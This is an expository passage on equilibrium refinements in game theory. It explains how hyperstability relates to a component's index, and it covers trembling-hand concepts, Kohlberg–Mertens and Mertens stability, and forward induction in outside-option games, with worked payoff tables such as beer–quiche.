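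## Which components are essential in every equivalent game

Checking hyperstability directly from its definition is impractical because every game has infinitely many equivalent games, each with its own small perturbations. Srihari Govindan and Robert Wilson replaced this check with one integer, the index of the component in the original game. Their theorem concerns a slightly stronger property, uniform hyperstability.

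### Fixing the margin before the equivalent game

Write $G' \sim G$ if two games are equivalent. For a profile $\sigma$ of $G'$, let $[\sigma]$ be the profile of $G$ that we get by replacing redundant strategies with the mixtures they duplicate. A component $C$ of $G$ is hyperstable if

$$\forall \varepsilon>0\;\; \forall G'\sim G\;\; \exists \delta>0\;\; \forall G'' \text{ with } d(G',G'')<\delta\;\; \exists \sigma\in E(G''):\; d([\sigma],C)<\varepsilon,$$

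and uniformly hyperstable if

$$\forall \varepsilon>0\;\; \exists \delta>0\;\; \forall G'\sim G\;\; \forall G'' \text{ with } d(G',G'')<\delta\;\; \exists \sigma\in E(G''):\; d([\sigma],C)<\varepsilon.$$

The two conditions differ only in the order of "for every equivalent game" and "there is a $\delta$". Under hyperstability, $\delta$ may shrink towards zero as we add redundant strategies to the table, while uniform hyperstability requires one $\delta$ that works however many we add. A common $\delta$ is reasonable to require because a redundant strategy's payoffs are averages of payoffs already in the table, so adding one does not change the scale of the payoffs.

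The stronger condition better suits the practical argument for hyperstability. An analyst who worries about having left out options that nearly duplicate a mixture does not know how many are missing. If the safe $\delta$ shrinks to zero as that number grows, then under hyperstability no single error size is safe in all cases.

Govindan and Wilson (2005) proved in *Essential Equilibria* that the connected uniformly hyperstable sets of a finite game are exactly its topologically essential components, which are the components with nonzero index. Von Schemde had already proved this for two-player games with an outside option. It follows that a connected set smaller than a component, such as part of the interval of equilibria in the one-player tie between A and B, is not uniformly hyperstable.

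In the title of that paper, "essential" means having nonzero index. Govindan and Wilson (2025), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, keep this usage. Jiang's essential components are the payoff-essential ones, and a game can have more of these than components with nonzero index. For example, the component with Out in Hauk and Hurkens's game is essential in Jiang's sense but not in Govindan and Wilson's. Govindan and Wilson's 2004 draft uses "hyperstable" for what the published paper calls uniformly hyperstable. Its main theorem states that a component is hyperstable if and only if its index is nonzero. This proves the version of Hauk and Hurkens's revised conjecture with a uniform $\delta$, though the wording suggests a proof of the conjecture itself.

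### Nonzero index gives a common margin

The easier half of the theorem extends the earlier proof that a component with nonzero index is payoff-essential. Suppose $G$ has no redundant strategies and $C$ has index $d \neq 0$. The earlier proof uses an open set $U$ around $C$ and a number $m > 0$ such that, at every profile on the boundary of $U$, some player can gain at least $m$ by switching to a pure strategy. Changing each payoff by less than $m/2$ therefore cannot create an equilibrium on the boundary.

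In any equivalent game $G'$, a profile that reduces to a profile on the boundary of $U$ gives the players the same payoffs as that boundary profile, and the pure strategy that gained at least $m$ is still available. If every payoff in $G'$ changes by less than $m/2$, switching to it remains profitable, so no equilibrium of the changed game reduces to the boundary. Redundant strategies do not affect the index either, so the indices of the equilibria that reduce to profiles in $U$ still sum to $d$, and at least one such equilibrium exists.

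This argument doesn't depend on how many strategies $G'$ has. For the mixed equilibrium of the two-strategy coordination game, the earlier calculation gave a margin of 0.04 for a tolerance of 0.1. The same margin works after we add a thousand lotteries over L and R to each player's list of strategies.

The argument also applies to the sign of the index. *On Sustainable Equilibria* considers an axiom called uniform robustness, which requires every slightly perturbed equivalent game to have a *solution* near the original solution. An equilibrium that the theory rejects does not count. Suppose the solutions are the components with positive index. If the indices near $C$ sum to a positive number after the perturbation, at least one of them is positive, so the axiom holds.

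### Zero index: from a map to a payoff table

For the other half, suppose that $C$ has index zero, and let $U$ be a closed neighbourhood of $C$ containing no other equilibria. For every $\delta > 0$, Govindan and Wilson construct an equivalent game and perturb it by at most $\delta$ so that no equilibrium of the perturbed game reduces to a profile in $U$.

The construction begins with a continuous map $h$ that sends each profile to a profile of near-best replies and has no fixed point in $U$. Such a map exists because the index is zero. In the entry game, Player 2 is almost indifferent between ℓ and r near the component with Out, since Player 1 hardly ever enters. So $h$ can set Player 2's reply to ℓ everywhere near that component. It then has no fixed point there, because Player 2 would play ℓ for certain at a fixed point, while every equilibrium in the component gives r a probability of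 at least 1/3.

The aim is to reward players for following $h$. Because a player's expected payoff is linear in their own probabilities, this requires the reply that $h$ prescribes for each player to depend only on the other players' strategies. In general, it also depends on the player's own strategy.

Govindan and Wilson solve this by having each player also name a pure strategy of the next player, with the last player naming one for the first. The names don't affect payoffs, so they only split each pure strategy into several copies. A new map $h^*$ has each player name the strategy the next player is using, and it computes each player's reply from what the previous player has named instead of from the player's own strategy. At a fixed point of $h^*$ all the names are accurate, so the strategies in use would be a fixed point of $h$. Since $h$ has no fixed point near the component, neither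 does $h^*$. In a game with an outside option, this step creates the several copies of Out that von Schemde's example needs.

Because the replies given by $h$ are nearly best, small bonuses can make them best. Govindan and Wilson divide each player's set of mixed strategies into small simplices and add all the corners of these simplices as redundant pure strategies. They choose bonuses, varying continuously with the other players' strategies, under which the only best replies to a profile $\sigma$ are corners of the simplices that contain $h(\sigma)$. If $\sigma$ were an equilibrium under its own bonuses, it would be a mixture of those corners and so lie in those simplices too. But throughout $U$ the distance between $\sigma$ and $h(\sigma)$ exceeds some fixed positive number, and the simplices are smaller than that, so no profile in $U$ is an equilibrium under its own bonuses.

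### Making ordinary payoffs reproduce the bonuses

A finite payoff table still cannot produce bonuses that vary in such a complicated way with a player's mixture. Suppose Player 2 plays L with probability $y$ and R otherwise, and we want Player 1's bonus for T to be $\delta$ at $y = 1/2$, zero at $y = 0$ and $y = 1$, and linear between these points. With only the columns L and R, Player 1's expected bonus is linear in $y$, so if it is zero at $y = 0$ and $y = 1$, it is also zero at $y = 1/2$.

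Suppose we add a column H, in which Player 2 tosses a fair coin between L and R, and give Player 1 the bonus $\delta$ at (T, H). Player 2 can now play L half the time either by choosing H, which gives Player 1 the bonus for playing T, or by mixing L and R directly, which does not. Player 2 gets the same payoff either way, so has no reason to prefer H.

Player 2 has a reason to use H if choosing L or R directly reduces Player 2's payoff by a small amount $\alpha$ and choosing H does not. To play L with probability 1/4, Player 2 could choose L a quarter of the time and R otherwise, which loses $\alpha$. Choosing H half the time and R the other half gives the same mixture but loses only $\alpha/2$ on average. No other way of producing the mixture loses less, so Player 2 uses this one, and Player 1's expected bonus is $\delta/2$, as intended.

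As a function of $y$, the lowest possible cost is $\alpha\,|2y-1|$. This function is convex, and it is linear on each half of the interval but not across the middle, so mixing only the two neighbouring points of the subdivision minimizes the cost. With more strategies, the proof uses a convex function that is linear on exactly the cells of a subdivision. Some subdivisions have no such function, so Govindan and Wilson first refine theirs into one that does. Each player then mixes only the corners of a single cell. Govindan and Wilson also make the desired bonuses multilinear on each combination of cells, so the table reproduces them exactly.

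The cost also slightly distorts the players' choice of which mixture to play, so Govindan and Wilson let $\alpha$ shrink to zero while keeping the bonuses fixed. Suppose there were equilibria near $C$ for arbitrarily small $\alpha$. Then some subsequence of them would converge to an equilibrium of the game without the cost. In the limit each player would still use only the corners of one cell, so the bonuses would still be the intended ones. The limit would then reduce to a profile in $U$ that is an equilibrium under its own bonuses, but no such profile exists. The perturbed game therefore has no equilibrium near $C$ for small enough $\alpha$.

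For each $\delta$, the construction gives an equivalent game in which a perturbation no larger than $\delta$ removes the component. A smaller $\delta$ may require finer subdivisions, and so a larger equivalent game. The construction therefore refutes uniform hyperstability, but refuting plain hyperstability would require a single equivalent game in which arbitrarily small perturbations remove the component.

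### One equivalent game is enough for generic trees

Lucas Pahl and Carlos Pimienta found such a game for components of index zero in two-player extensive-form games with generic payoffs. In *Robust Equilibria in Generic Extensive form Games*, they prove that a component in these games is hyperstable if and only if its index is nonzero. This confirms Hauk and Hurkens's revised conjecture for this class of games.

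The proof focuses on the part of the tree that players do not reach under an equilibrium outcome, which Pahl and Pimienta call the excluded game. In the entry game, the excluded game for the outcome Out is the simultaneous-move game that follows entry. Its payoffs are (3, 1) at (L, ℓ), (1, 3) at (R, r) and (0, 0) elsewhere.

Out is a best reply as long as Player 2 plays r with probability $q \ge 1/3$. The profiles of the excluded game that satisfy this condition form the supporting polytope. The excluded game has three equilibria, and two of them lie inside the polytope. One is (R, r), which has index +1. The other is the mixed equilibrium in which Player 1 plays L with probability 3/4 and Player 2 plays r with probability 3/4, which has index −1. The third equilibrium, (L, ℓ), lies outside the polytope, so the indices inside it sum to zero.

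We can picture this with a function of $q$ whose graph crosses the diagonal at 0, 3/4 and 1. The graph lies below the diagonal just above $q = 1/3$ and crosses upwards at 3/4. If we pull the graph down to the right of 1/3 until it stays below the diagonal, we remove the fixed points at 3/4 and 1 without changing the graph to the left of 1/3. Pahl and Pimienta make the corresponding change to the excluded game. Using techniques adapted from Govindan and Wilson, they add redundant strategies and alter the payoffs of the enlarged game so that it has no equilibrium in the supporting polytope. Payoffs at profiles outside the polytope hardly change, but payoffs inside it must change a lot because (R, r) is a strict equilibrium and persists under all small changes.

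A chance move makes this large change count as a small perturbation. Before the players act, Nature draws one of two games. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the players play the original entry game, with redundant strategies added after entry. With probability $\varepsilon$ they play the altered excluded game straight away. Only Player 1 observes the draw, so Player 2, when called to move, cannot tell whether Player 1 chose to enter or Nature chose the altered game.

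This game has no equilibrium in which Player 1 always chooses Out when Out is available. In such an equilibrium, Player 2 would move only in the altered game, so the players' strategies there would have to form an equilibrium of it. For Out to be a best reply, Player 2's strategy would also have to belong to the supporting polytope. But the altered game has no equilibrium in which Player 2's strategy belongs to that polytope.

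Player 1 might instead enter with a small positive probability. Player 1 must then be indifferent between entering and taking 2 from Out, which puts Player 2's strategy on the edge of the polytope, at $q = 1/3$. The altered and unaltered payoffs are almost equal there, so Player 2 faces almost the same game in both cases and replies to an average of Player 1's strategies in the two. Each of these strategies is close to a best reply, so the excluded game would have a near-equilibrium at the edge. But at $q = 1/3$ Player 1's only best reply after entry is L, and Player 2's only best reply to L is ℓ. Therefore, no equilibrium of the perturbed game is close to the component with Out.

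When $\varepsilon = 0$, the altered game is never played, so Player 1's plans for it make no difference and the table reduces to that of the original entry game. The plans "Out, but L in the altered game" and "Out, but R in the altered game" are then copies of Out, so adding the chance move also adds these copies. The list of strategies stays the same as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so the same equivalent game works for every size of perturbation.

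A simpler construction works for the entry game. Instead of the altered game, Nature could choose a game that gives Player 2 a payoff of 1 for ℓ and 0 for r, whatever Player 1 does. The chance move then gives ℓ an advantage of $\varepsilon$ over r after Out, which removes the component as the small bonus did before.

The general construction is useful in games like Hauk and Hurkens's, where no bonus of that kind works. In that game, the excluded game is the three-by-three game after entry, and the supporting polytope corresponds to the hexagon of Player 2's mixtures. Four of the five equilibria after entry lie inside the polytope. The fifth, (T, L), has index +1, so the indices of the other four sum to zero. The component with Out is therefore not hyperstable, and we can show this without searching for a mixture of L and C in the ratio 61 to 20.

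### What "generic" excludes

Here too, "generic" means that the payoffs at the ends of a fixed tree avoid certain coincidences. Pahl and Pimienta's assumptions ensure in particular that all equilibria in a component produce the same outcome.

Lowering both players' payoffs from Out to 1 in the entry game creates a forbidden coincidence, because Player 1 then gets 1 from both Out and (R, r). The equilibria with Out now require $q \ge 2/3$. At $q = 1$, Player 1 can mix Out and R in any proportion, and r is still a best reply for Player 2. A single component therefore contains Out, (R, r) and every mixture of the two, so there is no longer a single outcome to keep or a single game to exclude. Any small change in Player 1's payoff from Out removes the coincidence.

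### Beer and quiche

One of the economic examples in *Robust Equilibria in Generic Extensive form Games* is the beer–quiche game of In-Koo Cho and David Kreps, a standard signalling model. Player 1 is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only Player 1 knows which. Player 1 chooses beer or quiche for breakfast. Player 2 sees the choice and decides whether to fight. Player 2 gets 1 for fighting a weak opponent or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. With the usual payoffs, Player 1 gets 1 for having the preferred breakfast and 2 for avoiding a fight.

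| Player 1's type and breakfast | No fight | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, beer | 3 | 1 |
| Strong, quiche | 2 | 0 |
| Weak, beer | 2 | 0 |
| Weak, quiche | 3 | 1 |

The equilibria form two components. In one, both types drink beer, and Player 2 leaves beer drinkers alone but would, with probability at least 1/2, fight anyone who ate quiche. In the other, both types eat quiche, and Player 2 would, with probability at least 1/2, fight anyone who drank beer. The play after beer is not a subgame, because Player 2 does not know which type drank it. An excluded game need not be a subgame either.

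A small bonus to Player 2 for planning not to fight beer drinkers removes the quiche component. Near that component, the weak type gets about 3 from quiche and at most 2 from beer, so only the strong type would drink beer. With the bonus, Player 2 strictly prefers not to fight beer drinkers, and the strong type then switches to beer for a payoff of 3 instead of about 2. The quiche component is therefore not payoff-essential, so its index must be zero. By the sum rule, the beer component has index +1, so it is hyperstable, and we can conclude this without examining any equivalent games.

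Pahl and Pimienta also apply the theorem to repeated games and to Michael Spence's model of education as a signal to employers. In a game with perfect information, players move one at a time and see all earlier moves. Govindan and Wilson note that such a game, if its payoffs are generic, has only one hyperstable component, and all equilibria in that component lead to the outcome of backward induction. In the market game in which Player 1 can gain from entering, that outcome is entry followed by accommodation.

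When the sum rule and a few strict equilibria are not enough to determine a component's index, one can calculate it from the original payoffs. Lloyd Shapley published a formula for generic two-player games in 1974, and Anne Balthasar extended it to other two-player games in 2009. For game trees with any number of players, Pahl gives a method for equilibrium outcomes that reach every end of the tree with positive probability and have no other equilibrium outcomes nearby. The method describes each player's strategy by the probabilities of that player's possible last moves. Strategies that lead to the same play then have the same description, so the outcome corresponds to a single profile. Pahl converts the problem into a payoff table with an isolated equilibrium that uses every pure strategy and has the same index as the original component.

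### More players and other finite games

According to Govindan and Wilson, a second paper by Pahl and Pimienta extends the theorem to generic trees with any number of players. Hyperstability, uniform hyperstability and nonzero index are equivalent for these games.

It is not known whether every hyperstable component of a finite game has nonzero index. For almost all payoff tables the answer is yes, because each component is a single regular equilibrium with index +1 or −1. The difficult cases are tables with ties that do not come from a generic tree, including those in which one component contains many outcomes. Govindan and Wilson conjecture that some of these tables have a hyperstable component with index zero. Such a component would have a positive safety margin in every equivalent game, but no positive lower bound would hold across all of those games.

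## Payoff changes compared with trembles in play

Hyperstability protects a prediction against errors in the payoffs. Other tests keep the payoffs fixed and let the players make mistakes, an idea Reinhard Selten introduced in 1975. In his models, players occasionally "tremble" and play a strategy they did not intend, and the probability of these mistakes then shrinks to zero.

### Perfect and proper equilibria

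We force trembles on a game by requiring each player $i$ to play each pure strategy $a$ with probability at least some $\eta_i(a) > 0$. In an equilibrium of this constrained game, no player can gain by switching to another mixed strategy that meets these minimums. An equilibrium of the original game is *perfect* if it is the limit of equilibria of some sequence of constrained games whose minimum probabilities tend to zero.

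In Nash's example, (B, R) is not perfect, because T is better than B whenever Player 2 plays L with positive probability. More generally, van Damme notes that no perfect equilibrium of a payoff table uses a weakly dominated strategy. In two-player games, every equilibrium without weakly dominated strategies is perfect.

An equilibrium has to withstand only one sequence of trembles, so an odd pattern of mistakes can support a bad equilibrium. This can happen in the market game where Player 1 gains by entering if Player 2 accommodates, once Player 1 also has a reckless way of entering.

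| | Accommodate | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **In** | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| **Reckless** | −2, 0 | −2, 1 |

Without the Reckless row, Fight is weakly dominated, so (Out, Fight) is not perfect. Adding Reckless makes (Out, Fight) perfect, even though Reckless is worse for Player 1 than either other row. This is because Player 2 does better with Fight if Player 1 trembles to Reckless more than twice as often as to In.

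In 1978, Roger Myerson responded by requiring worse mistakes to be much rarer. An equilibrium is *proper* if it is the limit, as $\varepsilon \to 0$, of profiles in which each player uses every pure strategy with positive probability and, whenever one strategy earns that player less than another, plays the worse one at most $\varepsilon$ times as often as the better one. Reckless always earns less than In, so Player 1 must play it far less often than In. Player 2 then prefers to accommodate, so (Out, Fight) is not proper.

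Van Damme proved that a proper equilibrium of a payoff table leads to a quasi-perfect outcome in every game tree that has this table. In a quasi-perfect equilibrium, each player chooses optimally at each point of the tree, allowing for small mistakes by the other players but not for their own later mistakes.

Hillas and Kohlberg describe an example by Jean-François Mertens that shows why that last clause matters. Two people who agree on the right decision vote on which of them should make it. If each votes for the other, the right decision is made automatically, and if each votes for themselves, a coin toss decides who chooses. In the only equilibrium without weakly dominated strategies, both vote for themselves and then choose correctly. But if players worry about their own later slips, at least one of them is no less likely to slip than the other, and that person does better by voting for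 the other. Perfection in the tree therefore leads at least one player to use a weakly dominated strategy, a problem that quasi-perfection avoids.

### Every essential equilibrium is strictly perfect

In 1981 Akira Okada strengthened perfection by replacing "some sequence" with "every sequence" in its definition. An equilibrium is *strictly perfect* if, for every sequence of constrained games whose minimum probabilities tend to zero, these games have equilibria that converge to it.

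Kim (2014), in *Refinements of Perfect Equilibria*, credits van Damme with proving in 1983 that every essential equilibrium is strictly perfect. The proof rewrites the constrained game as an ordinary game with slightly different payoffs. Let $|\eta_i|$ be the sum of player $i$'s minimum probabilities. The player controls only the remaining probability, $1 - |\eta_i|$. Distributing it according to a mixed strategy $\tau_i$ results in

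$$\sigma_i = \eta_i + (1 - |\eta_i|)\,\tau_i.$$

We can write a new payoff table with the same pure strategies, where each cell contains the players' expected payoffs when they intend that combination of strategies but may slip. Because expected payoffs are linear in each player's probabilities, the expected payoffs from $\tau$ in the new table equal those from $\sigma$ in the old one. So $\tau$ is an equilibrium of the new game if and only if $\sigma$ is an equilibrium of the constrained game.

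The two payoff tables are close. Someone slips with probability at most $\sum_i |\eta_i|$, so if each player's payoffs in the original table differ by at most $M$, no payoff changes by more than $M\sum_i|\eta_i|$. Let $s$ be an essential equilibrium of the original game. When the trembles are small enough, the new game has an equilibrium $\tau$ close to $s$. Each probability in $\sigma_i$ is within $|\eta_i|$ of the corresponding probability in $\tau_i$, so $\sigma$ is also close to $s$. This holds for every sequence of trembles, so $s$ is strictly perfect.

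If every strategy in Nash's example has a minimum probability of 0.01, both players' expected payoffs at (T, R) rise from 0 to 0.0099, because Player 2 sometimes plays L by mistake. Their expected payoffs at (B, R) rise only to 0.0001. The trembles have the same effect as the small bonus at (T, R) that removed (B, R) earlier.

A strictly perfect equilibrium need not be essential, as the one-player tie between A and B shows. Every entry in the rewritten table is an average of 1 and 1, so no tremble can break the tie. Any mixture that plays both A and B remains available and optimal when the minimum probabilities are small enough. Each of these mixtures is therefore strictly perfect, but a small bonus for A or B leaves no equilibrium near it. Trembles can only average payoffs already in the table, so they produce only some of the possible payoff perturbations.

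In 1981, Elon Kohlberg proposed a stricter condition, which is related to strict perfection much as persistence is related to essentiality. An equilibrium is *truly perfect* if each player's strategy remains a best reply to every sufficiently small tremble by the others. Kim proves that every truly perfect equilibrium is both strictly perfect and proper. The equilibrium of matching pennies is essential, and hence strictly perfect, but it is not truly perfect, because if one player's coin is slightly biased, the other no longer wants to mix.

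### From single equilibria to stable sets

Some games have no strictly perfect equilibrium. In the following game, T is Player 1's best choice whatever Player 2 does.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **M** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

Apart from trembles, Player 1 always plays T. Player 2 strictly prefers L if Player 1 trembles to M more often than to B, and R if the reverse is true. No single equilibrium is close to both (T, L) and (T, R), so none is strictly perfect. All the equilibria are proper, though, because mistakenly playing M or B reduces Player 1's payoff equally. Kim also cites an example by Vermeulen and Jansen of a strictly perfect equilibrium that is not proper, so neither property implies the other.

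As with payoff perturbations, the solution is to consider sets of equilibria instead of single equilibria. A closed set of equilibria is *Kohlberg–Mertens stable* if every constrained game with small enough minimum probabilities has an equilibrium near the set, and no closed proper subset has this property. In the game above, (T, L) and (T, R) together form such a set.

Kohlberg and Mertens had already defined hyperstable sets, but these can contain weakly dominated strategies. In the market game where entry always lowers Player 1's payoff, the hyperstable component includes every plan of Player 2, even though Fight is weakly dominated. With trembles, Player 1 sometimes enters by mistake, so Player 2 strictly prefers to accommodate, and (Out, Accommodate) is a stable set by itself. It is not essential, because a bonus for planning to fight removes it. Kohlberg and Mertens tested sets with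 trembles instead of all payoff changes because they wanted solutions to contain no weakly dominated strategies, a requirement called admissibility.

Kohlberg and Mertens also defined an intermediate concept. Suppose each player is restricted to a polyhedron of mixed strategies that lies inside the full set and close to it. A closed set of equilibria is *fully stable* if every such restricted game has an equilibrium near the set, and no closed proper subset has the same property. These restrictions allow a player's mistakes to depend on what the player intended. Intending a weakly dominated strategy can then be better than intending the one that dominates it, if it leads to fewer harmful mistakes. Full stability therefore doesn't guarantee admissibility. Hauk and Hurkens recall that every hyperstable set contains a fully stable set, which in turn contains a Kohlberg–Mertens stable set.

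Kohlberg and Mertens knew that their stable sets have two defects. The sets need not be connected, as the pair (T, L) and (T, R) shows, and they can conflict with backward induction. Hillas and Kohlberg mention a game by Faruk Gul with a stable set whose outcome differs from that of the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if it remains an equilibrium in every part of the tree that forms a game of its own.

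Mertens repaired both defects by using the graph that pairs each combination of trembles with the equilibria of the constrained game. A set is *Mertens stable* if it is the limit, as the trembles shrink to zero, of a connected part of this graph whose projection onto the space of trembles is topologically essential. In the simplest version, the projection is essential if no deformation that keeps it fixed over the boundary turns it into a map that misses some trembles. Adding duplicate strategies can change which sets satisfy this version, so Mertens used a stronger one from algebraic topology. Govindan and Wilson explain that, under the stronger version, almost every combination of small trembles has the same nonzero number of equilibria in the chosen part of the graph, counted with signs. This count resembles the index, but with trembles in place of payoff changes.

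The last game shows the effect of requiring connectedness. Consider a graph whose horizontal plane gives the probabilities of slipping into M and B, and whose height is Player 2's probability of L. The height is near 1 where slips into M are more likely than slips into B, and near 0 where they are less likely. Where the two slips are equally likely, a vertical wall joins the two levels. Kohlberg and Mertens's definition leaves out the wall because the two levels provide an equilibrium for every tremble. Mertens's definition includes it, so the stable set consists of T with every mixture of L and R.

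In 1997, Robert Wilson objected to putting admissibility first. As Hauk and Hurkens summarise his argument, requiring admissibility when choosing between components lets in components that a payoff change can remove, and he blamed these for the counterintuitive examples of stable sets. He proposed choosing an essential component first and then using admissibility to choose among its equilibria. In the market game, this gives Out with Accommodate, the same answer as trembles. The two approaches give different answers in games where a player gives up an attractive outside option.

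### Van Damme's outside-option game

Forward induction means inferring what a player plans to do from what that player has already given up. In 1989, van Damme proposed a minimal condition for any theory consistent with this idea. Suppose one player in a generic two-player game can take an outside option or enter a second game, and exactly one reasonable equilibrium of the second game gives this player a higher payoff than the option. Then the player should enter, and both players should play that equilibrium.

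In the earlier entry game, trembles and payoff changes can both leave no equilibrium near the component with Out. Trembles do so if Player 1 slips into L more than three times as often as into R, which makes Player 2 prefer ℓ to r. Van Damme found a game in which trembles and payoff changes lead to different results.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **U** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 | 3, 0 |
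| **D** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 0, 3 |

The game after entry has three equilibria. Player 1 gets a payoff of 3 in (U, L) and only 1.5 in the other two, which are both mixed, so forward induction selects (U, L). If Player 2 plays C with probability $c$, Player 1 gets $3(1-c)$ from U and $3c$ from D, so Out is a best reply when $c$ is between 1/3 and 2/3.

Under trembles, Player 2's choice depends on how often Player 1 enters through U and through D. Player 2 is indifferent between L and C when U is twice as likely as D. If the minimum probability of U is less than twice that of D, Player 1 can play U a little more often to make Player 2 indifferent. Player 1 is willing to do this if Player 2 plays L with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3, since U then earns as much as Out. If the minimum probability of U is more than twice that of D, Player 1 plays D more often instead, and Player 2 plays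 L with probability 1/3 and C with probability 2/3. The two equilibria in which Player 1 plays Out and Player 2 plays one of these mixtures therefore form a Kohlberg–Mertens stable set. Two corresponding mixtures of C and R give another. Hillas and Kohlberg show that joining the two points of each set by a line segment gives Mertens-stable sets, which refuted van Damme's suggestion that Mertens stability might imply forward induction.

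Lowering Player 2's payoff at (Out, C) from 2 to $2-\delta$ removes all these equilibria, however small $\delta$ is. In an equilibrium that uses Out, Player 1 can use at most one of U and D, because the payoffs $3(1-c)$ and $3c$ cannot both be 2. If Player 1 uses U, then L is better than C for Player 2. If Player 1 uses D, then R is better than C, and if Player 1 uses neither, both are better. So Player 2 never plays C. But then U earns 3, so Player 1 would not choose Out. The only equilibrium left is (U, L).

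No pattern of trembles has this effect. C gives Player 2 a payoff of 2 whichever way Player 1 enters, while an even mixture of L and R gives 1.5, so trembles can never make C worse than both L and R.

Hillas and Kohlberg still defend the outside option. Player 1 may stay out because it is unclear whether Player 2 would play L or C. If Player 2 would play L with probability 1/3 and C with probability 2/3, Player 1 is indifferent between Out and D and strictly prefers both to U. If Player 1 then enters, Player 2 has no reason to conclude that Player 1 chose U. Hillas and Kohlberg also consider the component's zero index a poor reason to reject the outcome. The index is zero because (U, L) is strict, but the component contains two separate stable patterns, and they suspect that a suitable definition would give one of them index +1 and the other −1, which cancel.

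The defence is strongest if plans that Player 2 never carries out do not affect Player 2's payoff. As in the entry game, errors in the payoffs at the ends of the tree cannot produce the change that removes the component. That change becomes relevant if C requires some preparation, or if there is a small chance that Player 2 must act in another situation where C is a poor choice, because C then lowers Player 2's payoff even when Player 1 stays out.

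### An outside option with index +2

Wilson's procedure selects the forward-induction equilibrium in van Damme's game but not in some other games, including some with a mixed preferred equilibrium. Forward induction is itself less convincing in some of these games. In one of Hauk and Hurkens's examples, Player 1 gets 37.5 from the outside option and 37⅔ from the preferred equilibrium, in which both players mix evenly over three strategies. Even if Player 2 correctly infers that Player 1 will play this mixture, every reply is equally good for Player 2, and one of them leaves Player 1 with only 25, so entering may be unwise.

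A second example avoids this difficulty.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| **T** | 6, 6 | 2, 2 | 0, 7 |
| **M** | 2, 2 | 6, 6 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 7, 0 | 1, 1 |

After entry there are again three equilibria. In the first, Player 1 mixes evenly over T and M, Player 2 mixes evenly over L and C, and each gets 4. In the second, both players mix evenly over all three of their strategies and each gets 8/3. In the third, they play (B, R) and each gets 1. Only the first equilibrium gives Player 1 more than the outside option. If Player 1 mixes evenly over T and M, every best reply by Player 2 gives Player 1 a payoff of 4, so the forward induction argument fully applies.

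We can find the index of the preferred equilibrium by deleting Out, B and R, which are inferior replies to it. This leaves a coordination game, whose mixed equilibrium has index −1. The full game's only other component is the one with Out, so that component must have index +2. Both outcomes are therefore hyperstable, so choosing an essential component does not settle which one the players should expect. Combining Wilson's approach with Mertens stability does not help either, because Hauk and Hurkens find that each component contains a Mertens-stable set.

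The sign of the index is even a reason to prefer the outside option. The preferred equilibrium is a mixture in a coordination game, and players who adjust towards higher payoffs move away from it. Forward induction requires Player 2 to expect this equilibrium after entry, an expectation that is easier to justify by reasoning than by past play.

Hauk and Hurkens found that an evolutionary concept fits forward induction better. In 1992, Jeroen Swinkels defined an equilibrium evolutionarily stable set as a minimal closed set of equilibria that a population cannot leave when a small group enters and plays best replies to the resulting population. If the preferred equilibrium is such a set by itself, and all of Player 2's best replies to it give Player 1 a higher payoff than the outside option, then the component with the outside option is not such a set. Under these assumptions, the preferred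 equilibrium has index +1, so the other component has index zero. If that component were evolutionarily stable too, one could add strategies that remove the preferred equilibrium without changing the component's index. The component would then be the game's only one and would need index +1, which contradicts its index of zero. The result does not apply to the last example, where the preferred equilibrium has index −1. Some games also have no equilibrium evolutionarily stable set, which is a serious limitation of the concept.

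### Axioms for stability and for essentiality

In 2025 Govindan and Wilson compared the principles behind the two approaches. They start from an arbitrary solution concept, which assigns to each finite game one or more closed, connected sets of equilibria, called solutions. Their backward-induction axiom, B, requires every solution to contain a profile equivalent to a quasi-perfect equilibrium of any tree that has the game's payoff table. The axioms D\* and I\* require that adding irrelevant dominated strategies or irrelevant players leaves the solutions unchanged.

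Mertens stability satisfies all three axioms. Govindan and Wilson prove that, in generic game trees with any number of players, if another solution concept satisfies the axioms, each of its solutions contains a Mertens-stable set. In these games, all the equilibria in a solution lead to the same outcome, so the axioms allow only stable outcomes.

The beer–quiche game shows how the axioms exclude an outcome. Govindan and Wilson treat the strong and weak types as separate players and give the weak type a third strategy, which is slightly worse for it than an even mixture of beer and quiche. When the weak type uses this strategy, Player 2 faces the same situation as if both types were mixing evenly. Suppose the game tree has the weak type first decide whether to have quiche and, if not, choose between beer and the new strategy. In an equilibrium where everyone eats quiche, the new strategy is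 better than beer for the weak type because half the time it leads to quiche. Beer therefore comes from either the strong type or the new strategy, and in both cases Player 2 should think a strong opponent more likely. Player 2 then has no reason to fight beer drinkers, so the strong type switches to beer.

For components with nonzero index, Govindan and Wilson prove a parallel theorem with stronger axioms, D and I, in place of D\* and I\*. The two pairs of axioms differ in which additions to a game count as irrelevant. In Kohlberg and Mertens's simplest example, Player 1 has one strategy and Player 2 has two, L and R, which pay Player 2 the same. If Player 1 gains a second, strictly worse strategy against which L is better for Player 2, R becomes weakly dominated and admissibility leaves only L. If R is better against the new strategy, admissibility leaves only R.

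Axiom D requires the same solutions in all three games, so it conflicts with admissibility. Essentiality satisfies Axiom D by keeping every mixture of L and R in all three games, including the dominated ones. Axiom D\* applies only if the new strategy preserves Player 2's ranking of L and R, which here means that L and R must give Player 2 the same payoff against the new strategy. In larger games, a new strategy must look to the other players like some mixture of the old ones, at least when they consider small departures from the original game.

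Even without the axioms, Govindan and Wilson preferred stability, because they regard admissibility as fundamental and essentiality violates it. Comparing the axioms reveals a further shortcoming of essentiality, because Axioms D and I treat two games as equivalent even when players' beliefs after an unexpected move cannot be matched between them. In many economic games, whether an outcome is reasonable depends on those beliefs. This strengthens Govindan and Wilson's preference for stability. A reader who considers every small payoff error possible need not agree, since Mertens stability still admits the outside option in van Damme's game.

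The theorem also supports Wilson's earlier procedure of first choosing a component with nonzero index and then a stable set within it. Essentiality satisfies B, D\* and I\*, so in a generic tree every such component contains a Mertens-stable set. Hauk and Hurkens had only conjectured that every game has a Mertens-stable set in a component with positive index.

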